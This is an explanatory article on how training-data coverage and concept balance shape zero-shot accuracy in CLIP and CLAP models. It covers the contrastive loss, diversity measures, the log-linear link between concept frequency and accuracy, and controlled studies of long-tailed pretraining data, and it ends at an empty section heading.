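# How dataset coverage and balance affect generalisation in contrastive image-text and audio-text models

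## How contrastive models learn from pairs, and what coverage and balance mean

Contrastive image-text and audio-text models are neural networks that learn to match pictures or recordings with written descriptions. The best-known image-text model is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, and Microsoft published its audio counterpart, CLAP, a year later. Both learn from a corpus of pairs, each a picture or sound clip with its caption, and can then sort new images or sounds into categories chosen after training. What such a model recognises depends heavily on its corpus, and in web corpora a few concepts (the head) appear very often while most (the tail) appear rarely. Coverage is how much of a relevant set of concepts a corpus includes, and balance is how evenly its examples are spread across the concepts it does include. Researchers study both properties and ask how far either explains generalisation,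 which is accuracy on test examples the model never trained on.

### Two encoders and one loss

A contrastive model has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called a vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gave CLIP one encoder for images and one for text. The model linearly projects both outputs into a shared space and scales each vector to length one. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022), in *CLAP*, kept this scheme but replaced the image encoder with one that processes a spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time. CLIP's encoders started from random weights, whereas CLAP's had already been trained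 on two million audio clips and a large body of text, so CLAP learned from more than its 128,010 training pairs.

Training runs in batches. From N pairs the model computes all N × N similarities, of which N belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatched ones. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is low when each image is most similar to its own caption and each caption to its own image. Zhao, Ono and colleagues (2023), in *On the Language Encoder of Contrastive Cross-modal Models*, use one formula for both CLIP and CLAP. Averaged over the batch, it reads

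$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here s_ij is the similarity of image (or sound) i to caption j. The temperature τ is a learned number that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The first term measures how well the model picks out the caption that belongs to a given image, and the second measures how well it picks out the image that belongs to a given caption.

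Take a batch of three pairs with these similarities and a temperature of 0.1:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a wolf in snow" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photograph | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| wolf photograph | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| bus photograph | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Dividing by the temperature turns the wolf photograph's row into 4, 3 and 1. Exponentiating gives 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, so the wolf caption gets a probability of 20.1/77.4, or 0.26, and the penalty is −log 0.26 = 1.35. The dog and bus rows give probabilities of 0.87 and 0.96, with penalties of 0.14 and 0.04. The mean penalty over the rows is 0.51. The same calculation down the columns gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.47 and 0.96 and a mean penalty of 0.37. The loss is the average of the two means, 0.44, compared with 1.10 for a model that gives all three options equal probability. If training raises the wolf pair's own similarity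 from 0.3 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 0.17.

Nearly all the penalty comes from the wolf pair, because the batch also contains a dog. If the dog caption were replaced by a teapot caption with a similarity of 0.1 to the wolf photograph, the wolf caption's probability would rise from 0.26 to 0.79, although the model would be no better at telling wolves from dogs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes similar concepts more likely to appear together, but a concept that occurs once in a million pairs still appears in only about one batch in thirty. Two concepts that rare appear together in roughly one batch in a thousand.

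In *The Benefits of Balance*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2025) interpret the loss as a balancing operation. One half of the loss rescales the batch's similarity matrix so that every row has the same total, and the other half does the same for the columns. This differs from balance in a corpus, because it gives each pair equal weight regardless of concept. If seven in ten pairs show dogs, seven in ten rows are about dogs, and the loss does not correct this.

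### Zero-shot classification and retrieval

In zero-shot classification, a contrastive model uses its ability to match pairs to classify images or sounds without training on the test's labelled examples. The text encoder converts each class name into a vector, the image or audio encoder does the same for the input, and the model predicts the class whose text vector is closest to the input's vector. Radford and colleagues point out that every training step resembles such a test, with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

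The wording of class labels affects measured accuracy. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Placing each class name in the sentence "A photo of a …" raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 such templates added another 3.5. Elizalde and colleagues saw a similar spread on ESC50, a test of 50 everyday sounds, where five phrasings of the same labels gave accuracies from 78.6% to 82.6%. Differences of a few points between corpora are about as large as these effects, so they mean little unless the prompts match.

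In retrieval, the model ranks a pool of images or clips for a given caption, or captions for a given image or clip, rather than choosing among classes. The usual score is recall at k, the share of queries whose correct match is among the top k results, which depends on the size of the pool. Zhao and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on about 2.8 million pairs, and it ranked the right image first for 12.5% of captions on COCO, with 5,000 test images, and for 25.5% on Flickr30K, with 1,000.

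### What the main tests ask for

In ImageNet's standard evaluation, a model sorts 50,000 images into 1,000 classes, many of them fine-grained, such as breeds of dog or species of bird. Random guessing would be 0.1% accurate. CLIP's best model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A model needs training data with wide coverage to do well, because missing classes lower its accuracy. It also needs enough examples of similar classes to tell them apart.

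CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 10,000 test images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The subjects are mostly common things, so almost any large web corpus covers them. The images are difficult because they are only 32 by 32 pixels. Radford and colleagues doubt that CIFAR-10 corresponds to any real task and treat a zero-shot score on it largely as a measure of robustness to an unfamiliar kind of image. They suspect that CLIP is relatively weak on both sets partly because its training did not vary image scale. A poor CIFAR score is therefore only weak evidence that the training data lacked a concept.

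In COCO retrieval tests, a model must find the caption that fits a photographed scene, or the scene that fits a caption. The scenes usually contain several objects, few of them rare, from only 80 annotated classes, and each image has five captions written by different people. The task is hard because many images in the pool share the same objects, and the model must pick the one with the right combination and arrangement.

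AudioCaps tests the same skill for sound, with models matching clips from YouTube videos to sentences that describe everyday sounds in ordinary language. Its training portion supplied 44,292 of CLAP's 128,010 pairs, about a third, and Zhao and colleagues also train on AudioCaps before testing on it. A high AudioCaps score therefore often shows that a model generalises to new clips like those it trained on, whereas a CLIP model usually hasn't trained on ImageNet's images before being tested on them.

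### The image-text corpora

Five families of corpora recur in this research.

- CC3M holds 3.3 million web images with alt-text, the description a web page attaches to an image, after the strict cleaning that Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, describe.
- CC12M is their own larger set, 12.4 million pairs from the same method with looser filters and rawer text.
- YFCC100M contains 100 million Flickr photographs, of which some 15 million have a natural-language title or description in English; that subset is often called YFCC15M.
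- LAION is a series of open web corpora: LAION-400M, the English LAION-2B, and the 5.85 billion pairs of *LAION-5B* (2022), which an existing CLIP model filtered for agreement between image and text.
- DataComp, by Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, offers a pool of 12.8 billion web pairs as raw material for selection experiments, and a selected corpus of 1.4 billion called DataComp-1B.

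Most of these datasets are distributed as lists of web links, some of which stop working over time. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) could download only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in DataComp's smallest pool. Two laboratories that name the same dataset may therefore have trained on somewhat different data.

### Size, coverage, balance and quality

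Dataset size, the number of pairs, is a poor guide to accuracy. Gadre and colleagues compared corpora using the same model design and 13 billion samples seen, which counts every training example processed, including repeats. The model trained on LAION-400M reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and the one trained on LAION-2B, which is almost six times as large, reached 73.1%. OpenAI's private set of 400 million pairs gave 75.5%, and DataComp-1B gave 79.2%. Holding samples seen constant makes the comparison fair because every model gets the same amount of training. Smaller corpora are repeated more often, so with a budget of 12.8 billion samples, a corpus of 6.4 billion pairs gets two passes and one of 3.2 billion gets four.

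Studies disagree on how far a corpus can be cut without hurting accuracy. *InfCLIP* (2026) reports that a well-chosen 10–20% of CC12M beats the full set on ImageNet. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) also trained CLIP models on selected parts of CC12M, but every subset did worse than the full set. Their best 70% reached 30.9% on ImageNet, against 32.4% for the full set, and their best 10% reached only 6.4%. The two papers use different selection rules, and the training budget may matter as much. With the same number of passes over the data, a model trained on a tenth of the corpus gets a tenth of the updates. If it is instead trained on the same total number of samples, it sees each one ten times as often.

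Quality describes a single pair, mainly whether the caption fits the image or sound. It can fall as coverage grows, as it did from CC3M to CC12M. Two annotators rated 100 CC12M captions, and 76.6% fitted their image well, against a reported 90.3% for CC3M. But the number of captions mentioning "mangosteen" rose from 0 to 212, "sumo" from 1 to 661, and "jellyfish" from 456 to 2,901. One of the CC12M jellyfish pictures has a caption made up largely of hashtags and nouns, which would have been removed under CC3M's rules.

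Gains from quality filtering, which drops badly matched pairs, are also hard to interpret. The best filter Gadre and colleagues tried on their largest pool raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points over no filtering. Their filters selected pairs by caption keywords, image-vector comparisons or a minimum score for the match between image and text. Any of these methods can change which concepts remain and in what proportions, so the gain cannot be attributed to better matching alone.

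A corpus can also have coverage without balance, or balance without coverage. It may contain every concept on a list but have most of its pairs depict just one, or it may spread its pairs evenly over only a tenth of the list. Measuring coverage requires an outside list of the concepts that should be present, while measuring balance requires only the corpus. CLAP's weak results on speech seem to reflect a coverage problem. The model scored 17.8% on one test of recognising emotion in voices, where guessing gives 16.7%. Elizalde and colleagues attribute this to training captions that describe sound events and scenes but rarely mention what people say or how they say it.

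### What counts as a concept

Every figure for coverage or balance depends on the unit that a study counts, and researchers use four main kinds.

The simplest unit to count is the caption word, checked against a word list. CLIP's corpus and its open successor, MetaCLIP, both use this method. Words are easy to count, and they are what the text encoder reads. But word counts miss anything an image shows that its caption omits, and they depend on how the captions were cleaned. For example, "France" and "Africa" never occur in CC3M's captions because the cleaning step replaced place names with general terms, so their absence is not evidence that the dataset lacks photographs of those places.

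Detected objects are those that a recognition program tags in an image, whether or not the caption mentions them. The pipeline behind CC3M and CC12M used such tags to check that captions overlapped with the content of their images. A detector can only find concepts in its vocabulary, so any others go uncounted.

A third approach needs no vocabulary. An already trained encoder turns every item into a vector, and a clustering method such as k-means groups nearby vectors into clusters, each treated as a concept. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, the clusters have no names, and which items count as similar depends on the encoder. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, found that diversity measures could not detect differences in topic when the vectors came from a model built to detect writing style.

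Learned sparse features are the newest unit. Zhang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an image's vector as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. A feature may correspond to an object, a texture, a colour or a kind of background, and one photograph supports several. The resulting distribution is long-tailed, with generic features such as "bird" and "branch" at the head. To pick a subset S, they score it by

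$$F(S)=\sum_{c}\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\in S}x_i[c]\Big)$$

where x_i[c] is the strength of feature c in image i. The logarithm makes each further example worth less. One more unit of support for a feature that already has 700 adds 0.0014 to the score, and for a feature that has 10 it adds 0.087, about sixty times as much. They stop short of equalising the features, on the ground that an isolated oddity can be noise, and so they favour rare features that also occur in similar images nearby.

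### Measuring coverage and balance

Given a list of concepts and a count for each, the plainest measure of coverage is the share of the list that appears at least once. A stricter version asks for a minimum count, since a single example rarely teaches a model much. For balance, the usual starting point is Shannon entropy. If p_c is the share of examples that belong to concept c, then

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

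and exp(H) is the effective number of concepts: the number of equally common concepts that would give the same entropy.

Suppose 1,000 pairs cover four concepts with counts of 700, 200, 90 and 10. All four are present, so coverage is 100%. If a concept needs at least 50 examples to count as covered, coverage is 75%. The entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.217 + 0.046 = 0.834, and the effective number of concepts is exp(0.834), or about 2.3. This means the corpus is about as varied as one with 2.3 equally common concepts. Multiplying every count by a hundred changes neither the effective number nor coverage measured without a minimum, though the rarest concept now has 1,000 examples.

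The effective number also moves when someone redraws the boundaries between concepts and leaves every pair as it was:

| Change to the concept list | Counts | Concepts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 700, 200, 90, 10 | 4 | 2.30 |
| merge the two rarest | 700, 200, 100 | 3 | 2.23 |
| merge the two commonest | 900, 90, 10 | 3 | 1.43 |
| split the commonest in two | 350, 350, 200, 90, 10 | 5 | 3.74 |
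| split the commonest in seven | seven of 100, then 200, 90, 10 | 10 | 8.99 |

Splitting a concept with share p into m equal parts multiplies the effective number by m to the power p. Splitting a concept in two therefore multiplies it by 1.62 for the concept at 70% and by 1.007 for the concept at 1%. Whether a study counts "dog" once or counts seven breeds can change the effective number more than any change in the tail, so effective numbers from studies with different concept lists are not comparable.

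The effective number also changes little when a rare concept is lost. Deleting the ten examples of the rarest concept cuts coverage to 75% but lowers the effective number only from 2.30 to 2.20. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, address this with the Hill numbers, a family of measures from ecology whose order, q, controls how much rare kinds count. Order 0 counts the concepts present, which gives 4 in the example. Order 0.5 gives 2.84, and order 1 is exp(H), the 2.30 above. Infinite order depends only on the most common concept and gives 1/0.7, or 1.43. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 when rare items matter.

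All of these treat two concepts as either the same or wholly different. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure that allows for degrees of similarity. The Vendi score starts from a table of similarities between items, each from 0 to 1 in the simplest case, and divides the table by the number of items. It then takes the table's eigenvalues λ, which describe how far the items vary in independent directions, and computes exp(−Σ λ log λ). For a list of concepts with shares, it weights the table by those shares instead of dividing by the number of items. If no two concepts resemble each other, the eigenvalues equal the shares and the score equals exp(H). If the two most common concepts in the example have a similarity of 0.8 and the others stay distinct, the eigenvalues become 0.84, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.01, and the score falls from 2.30 to 1.78. At a similarity of 1, the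 score is 1.43, the same as if the two concepts were merged.

A diversity score based on similarity depends less on where category boundaries are drawn, but it depends on how similarity is defined. Friedman and Dieng compared images using the features of a standard ImageNet classifier and obtained scores of 43.9 for low-resolution ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 19.5 for CIFAR-10, which has ten. ImageNet scores far below its class count because many of its classes have similar features, while CIFAR-10 scores above its class count because images within a class vary. When similarity is measured by shared word sequences, the five human captions of a COCO image score 4.88 out of 5 on average, although all five describe the same picture. Random noise can also score highly, so Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

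The Vendi score also does not isolate balance. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or the distance between them. No measure responded to only one of these properties. On Wikipedia sentences, rankings by the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy. A corpus with a higher Vendi score than another may therefore have more concepts, a more even spread, or concepts that are further apart. Distinguishing between these requires counts over a fixed list of concepts.

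## Counting concepts in web data: frequency and zero-shot accuracy

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five image-text corpora and compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on those corpora. On average, accuracy on a concept rises with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples is associated with a roughly similar gain in percentage points. They conclude that CLIP models do well on zero-shot tests largely because the tested concepts were in the training data, and that further gains of this kind need exponentially more data. Later studies have found similar associations. Adding examples of a rare concept might not raise accuracy as much as the trend implies, because rare and common concepts also differ in other ways.

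### Counting in captions, images and both

The list of concepts comes from 27 test sets rather than from the corpora, so the counts measure how well a corpus covers the concepts in the tests. Seventeen of the sets are classification tests, including ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and their class names serve as concepts. Other concepts are nouns from the captions in COCO and Flickr30K, and the rest come from eight sets of prompts for image generators. Udandarao and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than five test examples.

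To count concepts in captions, they reduced nouns to their dictionary forms, so that "dogs" counts as "dog", and indexed which captions contain each word. A concept of several words counts wherever all its words occur, in any order. This rule can overcount a bird such as the bank swallow, since a caption about any swallow on a river bank would match, and undercount a car class such as "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan", which few captions spell out.

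For images, they used RAM++, a network that tags a picture with items from a supplied list. They gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and accepted a tag only if its probability reached 0.7. This threshold misses some objects but reduces false tags. The main analysis counts only pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept, so a photograph of a dog captioned "our summer holiday" is not counted for "dog".

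The same data show how often captions and images disagree. Udandarao and colleagues call a pair misaligned if no concept on the list appears in both the image and the caption, and they checked 200 random pairs per corpus by hand.

| Corpus | Misaligned pairs, automatic count | Misaligned pairs, hand check |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |
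| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |

YFCC15M does worst because Flickr users tend to describe the occasion rather than what the picture shows. LAION-400M does best, probably because of its CLIP filtering. The order of CC3M and CC12M is uncertain because each hand-checked figure is based on 200 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, and because raters in the original CC12M paper judged that CC3M's captions fit better.

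Concept frequencies are also correlated across corpora, with coefficients ranging from 0.63, between CC3M and LAION-400M, to 0.97, between CC12M and YFCC15M. In every corpus, more than two-thirds of the concepts are very rare relative to its size. Udandarao and colleagues infer that web data have a long tail however people collect them, so gathering more from the web will not even out the distribution. The individual correlations need some caution, because three of them cannot all be correct for a single list of concepts. CC3M and CC12M correlate with YFCC15M at 0.96 and 0.97, so their correlation with each other must be at least about 0.86 over the same list, but the reported value is 0.79. Either each pair of corpora has its own subset of concepts, perhaps those found in both, or one of the figures is wrong.

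### The log-linear relation

The accuracy figures come from ten CLIP models, each trained on CC3M, CC12M, YFCC15M or LAION-400M. (The fifth corpus, a subset of LAION, served for a parallel study of image generators.) For each model, Udandarao and colleagues sorted the concepts into bins by matched count, averaged the accuracy within each bin and plotted the averages against the logarithm of the count. The points lie close to a straight line:

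$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

Here n is the number of matched pairs for a concept, and b is the gain in accuracy, in points, associated with a tenfold increase in n.

Suppose b is 5 and a model is 40% accurate on concepts with 100 examples. The line predicts 45% at 1,000 examples, 50% at 10,000 and 60% at a million, so a gain of 20 points takes ten thousand times as much data. The first five points take 900 more examples, while going from 55% to 60% takes 900,000 more. If each pair showed only one concept, bringing 290 rare concepts up to a million examples each would take about 290 million pairs, or about 70% of the number in LAION-400M.

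The measured gains are about this size. The table shows average classification accuracy, in per cent, by number of matched pairs. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are image encoders, and ViT-L/14 is the larger.

| Corpus and encoder | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
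| YFCC15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Between the 1–10 bin and the last one, accuracy rises by an average of 9 points per tenfold step for CC3M, 10 for CC12M, 7 for YFCC15M and 6 for LAION-400M. The gains are uneven (5, 4 and 9 points for the smaller LAION-400M encoder), so the straight line is only an approximation.

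The trend also holds for recall at 1, 5 and 10 on COCO and Flickr30K, for three styles of prompt, for counts from captions or images alone, and for two modified training objectives. In CC3M and CC12M, the trend dips for concepts with more than about 10,000 pairs. Udandarao and colleagues attribute the dip to words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", and to broad words such as "dog", whose images vary widely.

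Accuracy also differs greatly between corpora at the same frequency. On concepts with 1–10 matched pairs, ViT-B/16 reached 12% after training on CC3M and 52% after training on LAION-400M, which is higher than the CC3M model's accuracy on concepts with thousands of pairs. The LAION-400M concepts in this range are probably not easier, since a concept with ten pairs among 400 million would rarely appear among three million at all. The models differ in training length as well as data, but much of their accuracy on rare concepts must come from pairs that show other things. On LAION-400M, moving from ViT-B/16 to the larger ViT-L/14 also raised accuracy on concepts with 1–10 pairs by 7 points, more than the 5 points associated with a tenfold increase in examples for ViT-B/16.

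A count of zero is also poor evidence that a concept is absent. Both LAION-400M models in the table do about as well on zero-count concepts as on those with 1–10 pairs. The captions may use a different name, or RAM++ may have missed the object. Udandarao and colleagues left zero counts out of their main plots for this reason, and the overall trend held when they included them.

### Two controls

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether common concepts score well simply because their many training images include some that closely resemble the test images. From LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, they removed the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's validation images. A model trained on the remaining 150 million pairs was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with concept frequency. Because the researchers measured similarity to ImageNet images,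 this control is stronger for ImageNet than for the other tests.

The second control used SynthCI-30M, a corpus of 30 million artificially generated images and captions whose mix of concepts differs from the web's. The trend appeared again, so it is unlikely to result from the web's particular mix of concepts. However, image generators learn from web data too, and Udandarao and colleagues found that three of them often drew rare birds and aircraft wrongly. Rare concepts in a synthetic corpus may therefore have worse images as well as fewer. A curator would want to know the effect of adding examples of one concept while keeping the rest of the corpus fixed, and neither control tests this.

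### Let It Wag!

Udandarao and colleagues also built an image test, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the concepts with the lowest counts in LAION-400M. Half of them have fewer than 98 matched pairs, but a few have several thousand, which raises the mean to 1,096. Many are kinds of bird, snake, dog, flower or aircraft, and others include eggnog and letter openers.

The researchers collected images from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and Bing, keeping only those dated after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data. They used software to remove outliers and near-duplicates, checked the remaining labels by hand, and then gave every class the same number of images. The final set has 130,000 images, or about 450 per concept.

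All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The paper's text gives the drop as up to 20 points, but in its full results the drop ranges from 11.5 to 36.8 points and exceeds 20 for 26 models. A good ImageNet score does not guarantee a similar score on rare concepts. With the same ViT-L/14 encoder, the DataComp model beat OpenAI's by 4 points on ImageNet but by 18 on Let It Wag! (63.0% to 45.3%).

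The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to Let It Wag! depends on model size as well as on how often the concepts occur. Among models trained on LAION-2B, going from the smallest encoder to the largest raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.6% to 80.1% and Let It Wag! accuracy from 41.8% to 63.5%, narrowing the gap from 24.8 to 16.6 percentage points.

Accuracy also depends on how hard the classes are to tell apart. Distinguishing an Airbus A310 from an MD-11, or one warbler from another, would be difficult even with plenty of examples, while ImageNet contains many easier classes. A fair test of how rarity affects accuracy would compare rare classes with common ones that look equally alike. Let It Wag! doesn't include this comparison, but papers such as *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) still use it to test performance on rare classes.

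### Predicting accuracy on a single concept

Average accuracy per frequency bin can follow a smooth line even when the accuracy of individual concepts varies widely. Suppose 1,000 concepts are split equally among five bins, each with ten times the frequency of the one before. Average accuracy rises by 5 points per bin, and individual concepts vary around their bin's average with a standard deviation of 25 points. Log frequency would then have a correlation of about 0.97 with the bin averages but about 0.27 with the accuracy of individual concepts. Frequency would account for only 7% of the variation among individual concepts.

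These numbers are invented, but real results also show a large difference between the two levels. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the correlation between frequency and accuracy across individual ImageNet classes is weak, and weaker still for larger corpora. Frequency can therefore help forecast average accuracy on a large group of rare concepts, but it is a poor predictor of accuracy on any one of them. A curator who used counts alone to decide which concepts need more data would pick many that the model already recognises well.

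### Adding examples of a rare concept

A trend across concepts describes how common concepts differ from rare ones, but it predicts the effect of new data only if the two groups are otherwise alike. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives an example where they differ in other ways. The word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, but colours are also easy to learn because they are usually visible and look much the same on shoes as on horses. "Before" has no consistent appearance, since the time before a game looks nothing like the time before an exam.

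*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) found that groups of concepts mentioned more often in LAION-400M captions generally score higher. It cautions that the groups also differ in how recognisable they are, how ambiguous their labels are and how well they suit the prompts. If common concepts tend to be easier for these reasons, the trend overstates how much extra examples would help.

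In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied rare concepts in LAION-400M and LAION-2B at about the same time as Udandarao and colleagues, and tried two ways of improving accuracy on them. They counted concepts in captions only, using ChatGPT to list synonyms for each concept and then searching the captions for them. They used the language model Llama 2 to discard irrelevant matches, such as "tiger shark" for the tiger, and adjusted the definitions they gave it until at least 85% of the retained captions in a small sample were relevant.

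Parashar and colleagues defined the tail as the least frequent fifth of each test's classes. Across nine tests, a model trained on LAION-2B averaged 58.4% accuracy on the tail and 68.6% on the other classes, a gap of 10.2 points. The equivalent model trained on LAION-400M had a gap of 13.2 points. On a test of 101 foods, however, the LAION-2B model was 3 points more accurate on the tail than on the other classes. On a test of textures, frequency and accuracy were only weakly related, which Parashar and colleagues attributed to overlapping labels such as "dotted" and "polka dotted".

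Their first method replaced each class name with its most common synonym in the captions, so "cash machine" became "ATM", a term about ten times as frequent. With no further training, the LAION-400M model's average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 56.9% on the tail and from 65.7% to 67.8% on the other classes. Some apparently rare concepts were therefore common things with unusual labels, and adding pictures of them would have addressed the wrong problem. On ImageNet, however, renaming raised tail accuracy by only 1 point, so labels explain little of the gap there.

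In the second method, Parashar and colleagues retrieved up to 500 images per class from LAION-400M and trained a new classification layer on them, leaving the model's encoders unchanged. They then combined this layer with the renamed text labels. Average accuracy over the nine tests rose from 62.7% to 68.5%. With only 100 images per class, it reached 67.6%. The model had already been trained on this corpus, so the gain came from using existing data more evenly rather than from wider coverage.

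Even so, the tail gained less than the other classes, 3.5 points against 6.8. For some land types in a satellite-image test, the search found at most one picture, and tail accuracy on that test fell from 23.9% to 19.2%. Balancing the classes works only if the corpus has enough suitable images of each. The experiment changed a layer on top of a finished model, so it does not show how more examples of a rare concept would affect contrastive training itself.

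### Frequency when concepts appear together

The 2024 paper counted each concept separately, but most photographs show several things. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied the same counting method to combinations of concepts. Three of them had also worked on the 2024 paper, so this is not an independent replication. They selected COCO and Flickr30K test examples whose objects all occurred in a model's training corpus but never all together.

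Wiedemer and colleagues summarised each example by the geometric mean of its objects' frequencies. An image with one object that occurs a million times and another that occurs 100 times gets a mean of 10,000, so a single rare object lowers the mean sharply. This mean predicted how likely a model was to place the right match in its top ten results. Models found images for new combinations about as well as for familiar ones, and did slightly worse at finding captions. The trend flattened for the best models as their recall approached 100%. The researchers recommend balancing object counts during curation because they consider rarer objects the bottleneck, but they did not test this by training a model on a balanced corpus.

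Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations matter even after allowing for the frequency of each part. They used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

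If two words each appear in 1% of captions, we would expect them to appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, their PMI is log 10.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with some other item, and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The model was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than on the 5% with the lowest. They then pasted small pictures of other items onto real ImageNet photographs and found a gap of 10 points. Pasting doesn't change how often the class appears in the training data, so class frequency cannot explain this gap. A much larger model reduced the gap on the generated images only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

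This result is compatible with the finding that models retrieve new combinations well, because the tasks differ. A retrieval caption usually names several of the objects in the scene, so recognising each one separately can be enough. In Qu and Xie's classification test, the correct label does not describe the second item, which may draw the model towards a wrong class. The same object frequencies can therefore support good retrieval while classification remains sensitive to unfamiliar combinations of objects.

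Retrieval scores can also be higher without the model better representing how concepts combine. *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (Guo and Wray, 2026) studied a related model that matches first-person kitchen videos with descriptions such as "cut onion". Verb-noun pairs that were more frequent in its training data had better retrieval scores, even after controlling for the frequency of each word. For frequent pairs, the model separated "cut onion" more clearly from "cut tomato", but slightly less clearly from "wash onion". Adjusting the scores for pair frequency improved retrieval further, with little change in how well the model told nouns or verbs apart.

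## A controlled study of why contrastive training tolerates uneven data

Supervised classifiers, which learn from class labels instead of captions, also tend to do better on classes with more training images. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy follows class frequency more closely in these classifiers than in CLIP, and ran roughly 400 training experiments to find out why. Their main explanation is that a contrastive model only has to tell apart the captions in its current batch, so common classes do not compete with rare ones at every step. Richer captions, more data and a wider range of concepts also reduce the effect of class imbalance.

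### How closely accuracy follows frequency

Wen and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the classes by frequency and by accuracy and compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ranks suit web data because a few very large classes can distort a correlation calculated on raw counts. For a CLIP model trained on YFCC15M, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy is 0.41, while the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.11 with raw counts and 0.38 with their logarithms.

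They also counted how often each model predicted each class. ImageNet's test set has the same number of images in every class, so a model that predicts common classes more often than rare ones is biased towards them.

| Training data | Frequency and accuracy: classifier | Frequency and accuracy: CLIP | Frequency and predictions: classifier | Frequency and predictions: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
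| ImageNet-Captions | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LAIONet | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| YFCC15M | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

ImageNet-Captions contains about 449,000 ImageNet images with their original Flickr text. LAIONet has 3.26 million LAION-400M images whose captions match an ImageNet class. The YFCC15M comparison is less even than the other two because a classifier can only use images with a class label, and only about 2.9 million YFCC15M captions name an ImageNet class.

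CLIP's advantage in accuracy is large on ImageNet-Captions and modest on LAIONet. The difference in predictions is much larger throughout. CLIP rarely picks a class just because it is common, yet its accuracy is still lower on rare classes. This is probably partly because rare classes are harder to recognise or less well learned.

The pattern also holds for 41 public CLIP models trained on corpora of 12 million to 2.5 billion pairs, though the correlation with accuracy is weaker for larger corpora. These models differ in many ways besides their data, so Wen and colleagues trained their own.

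### Captions, images, scale and extra concepts

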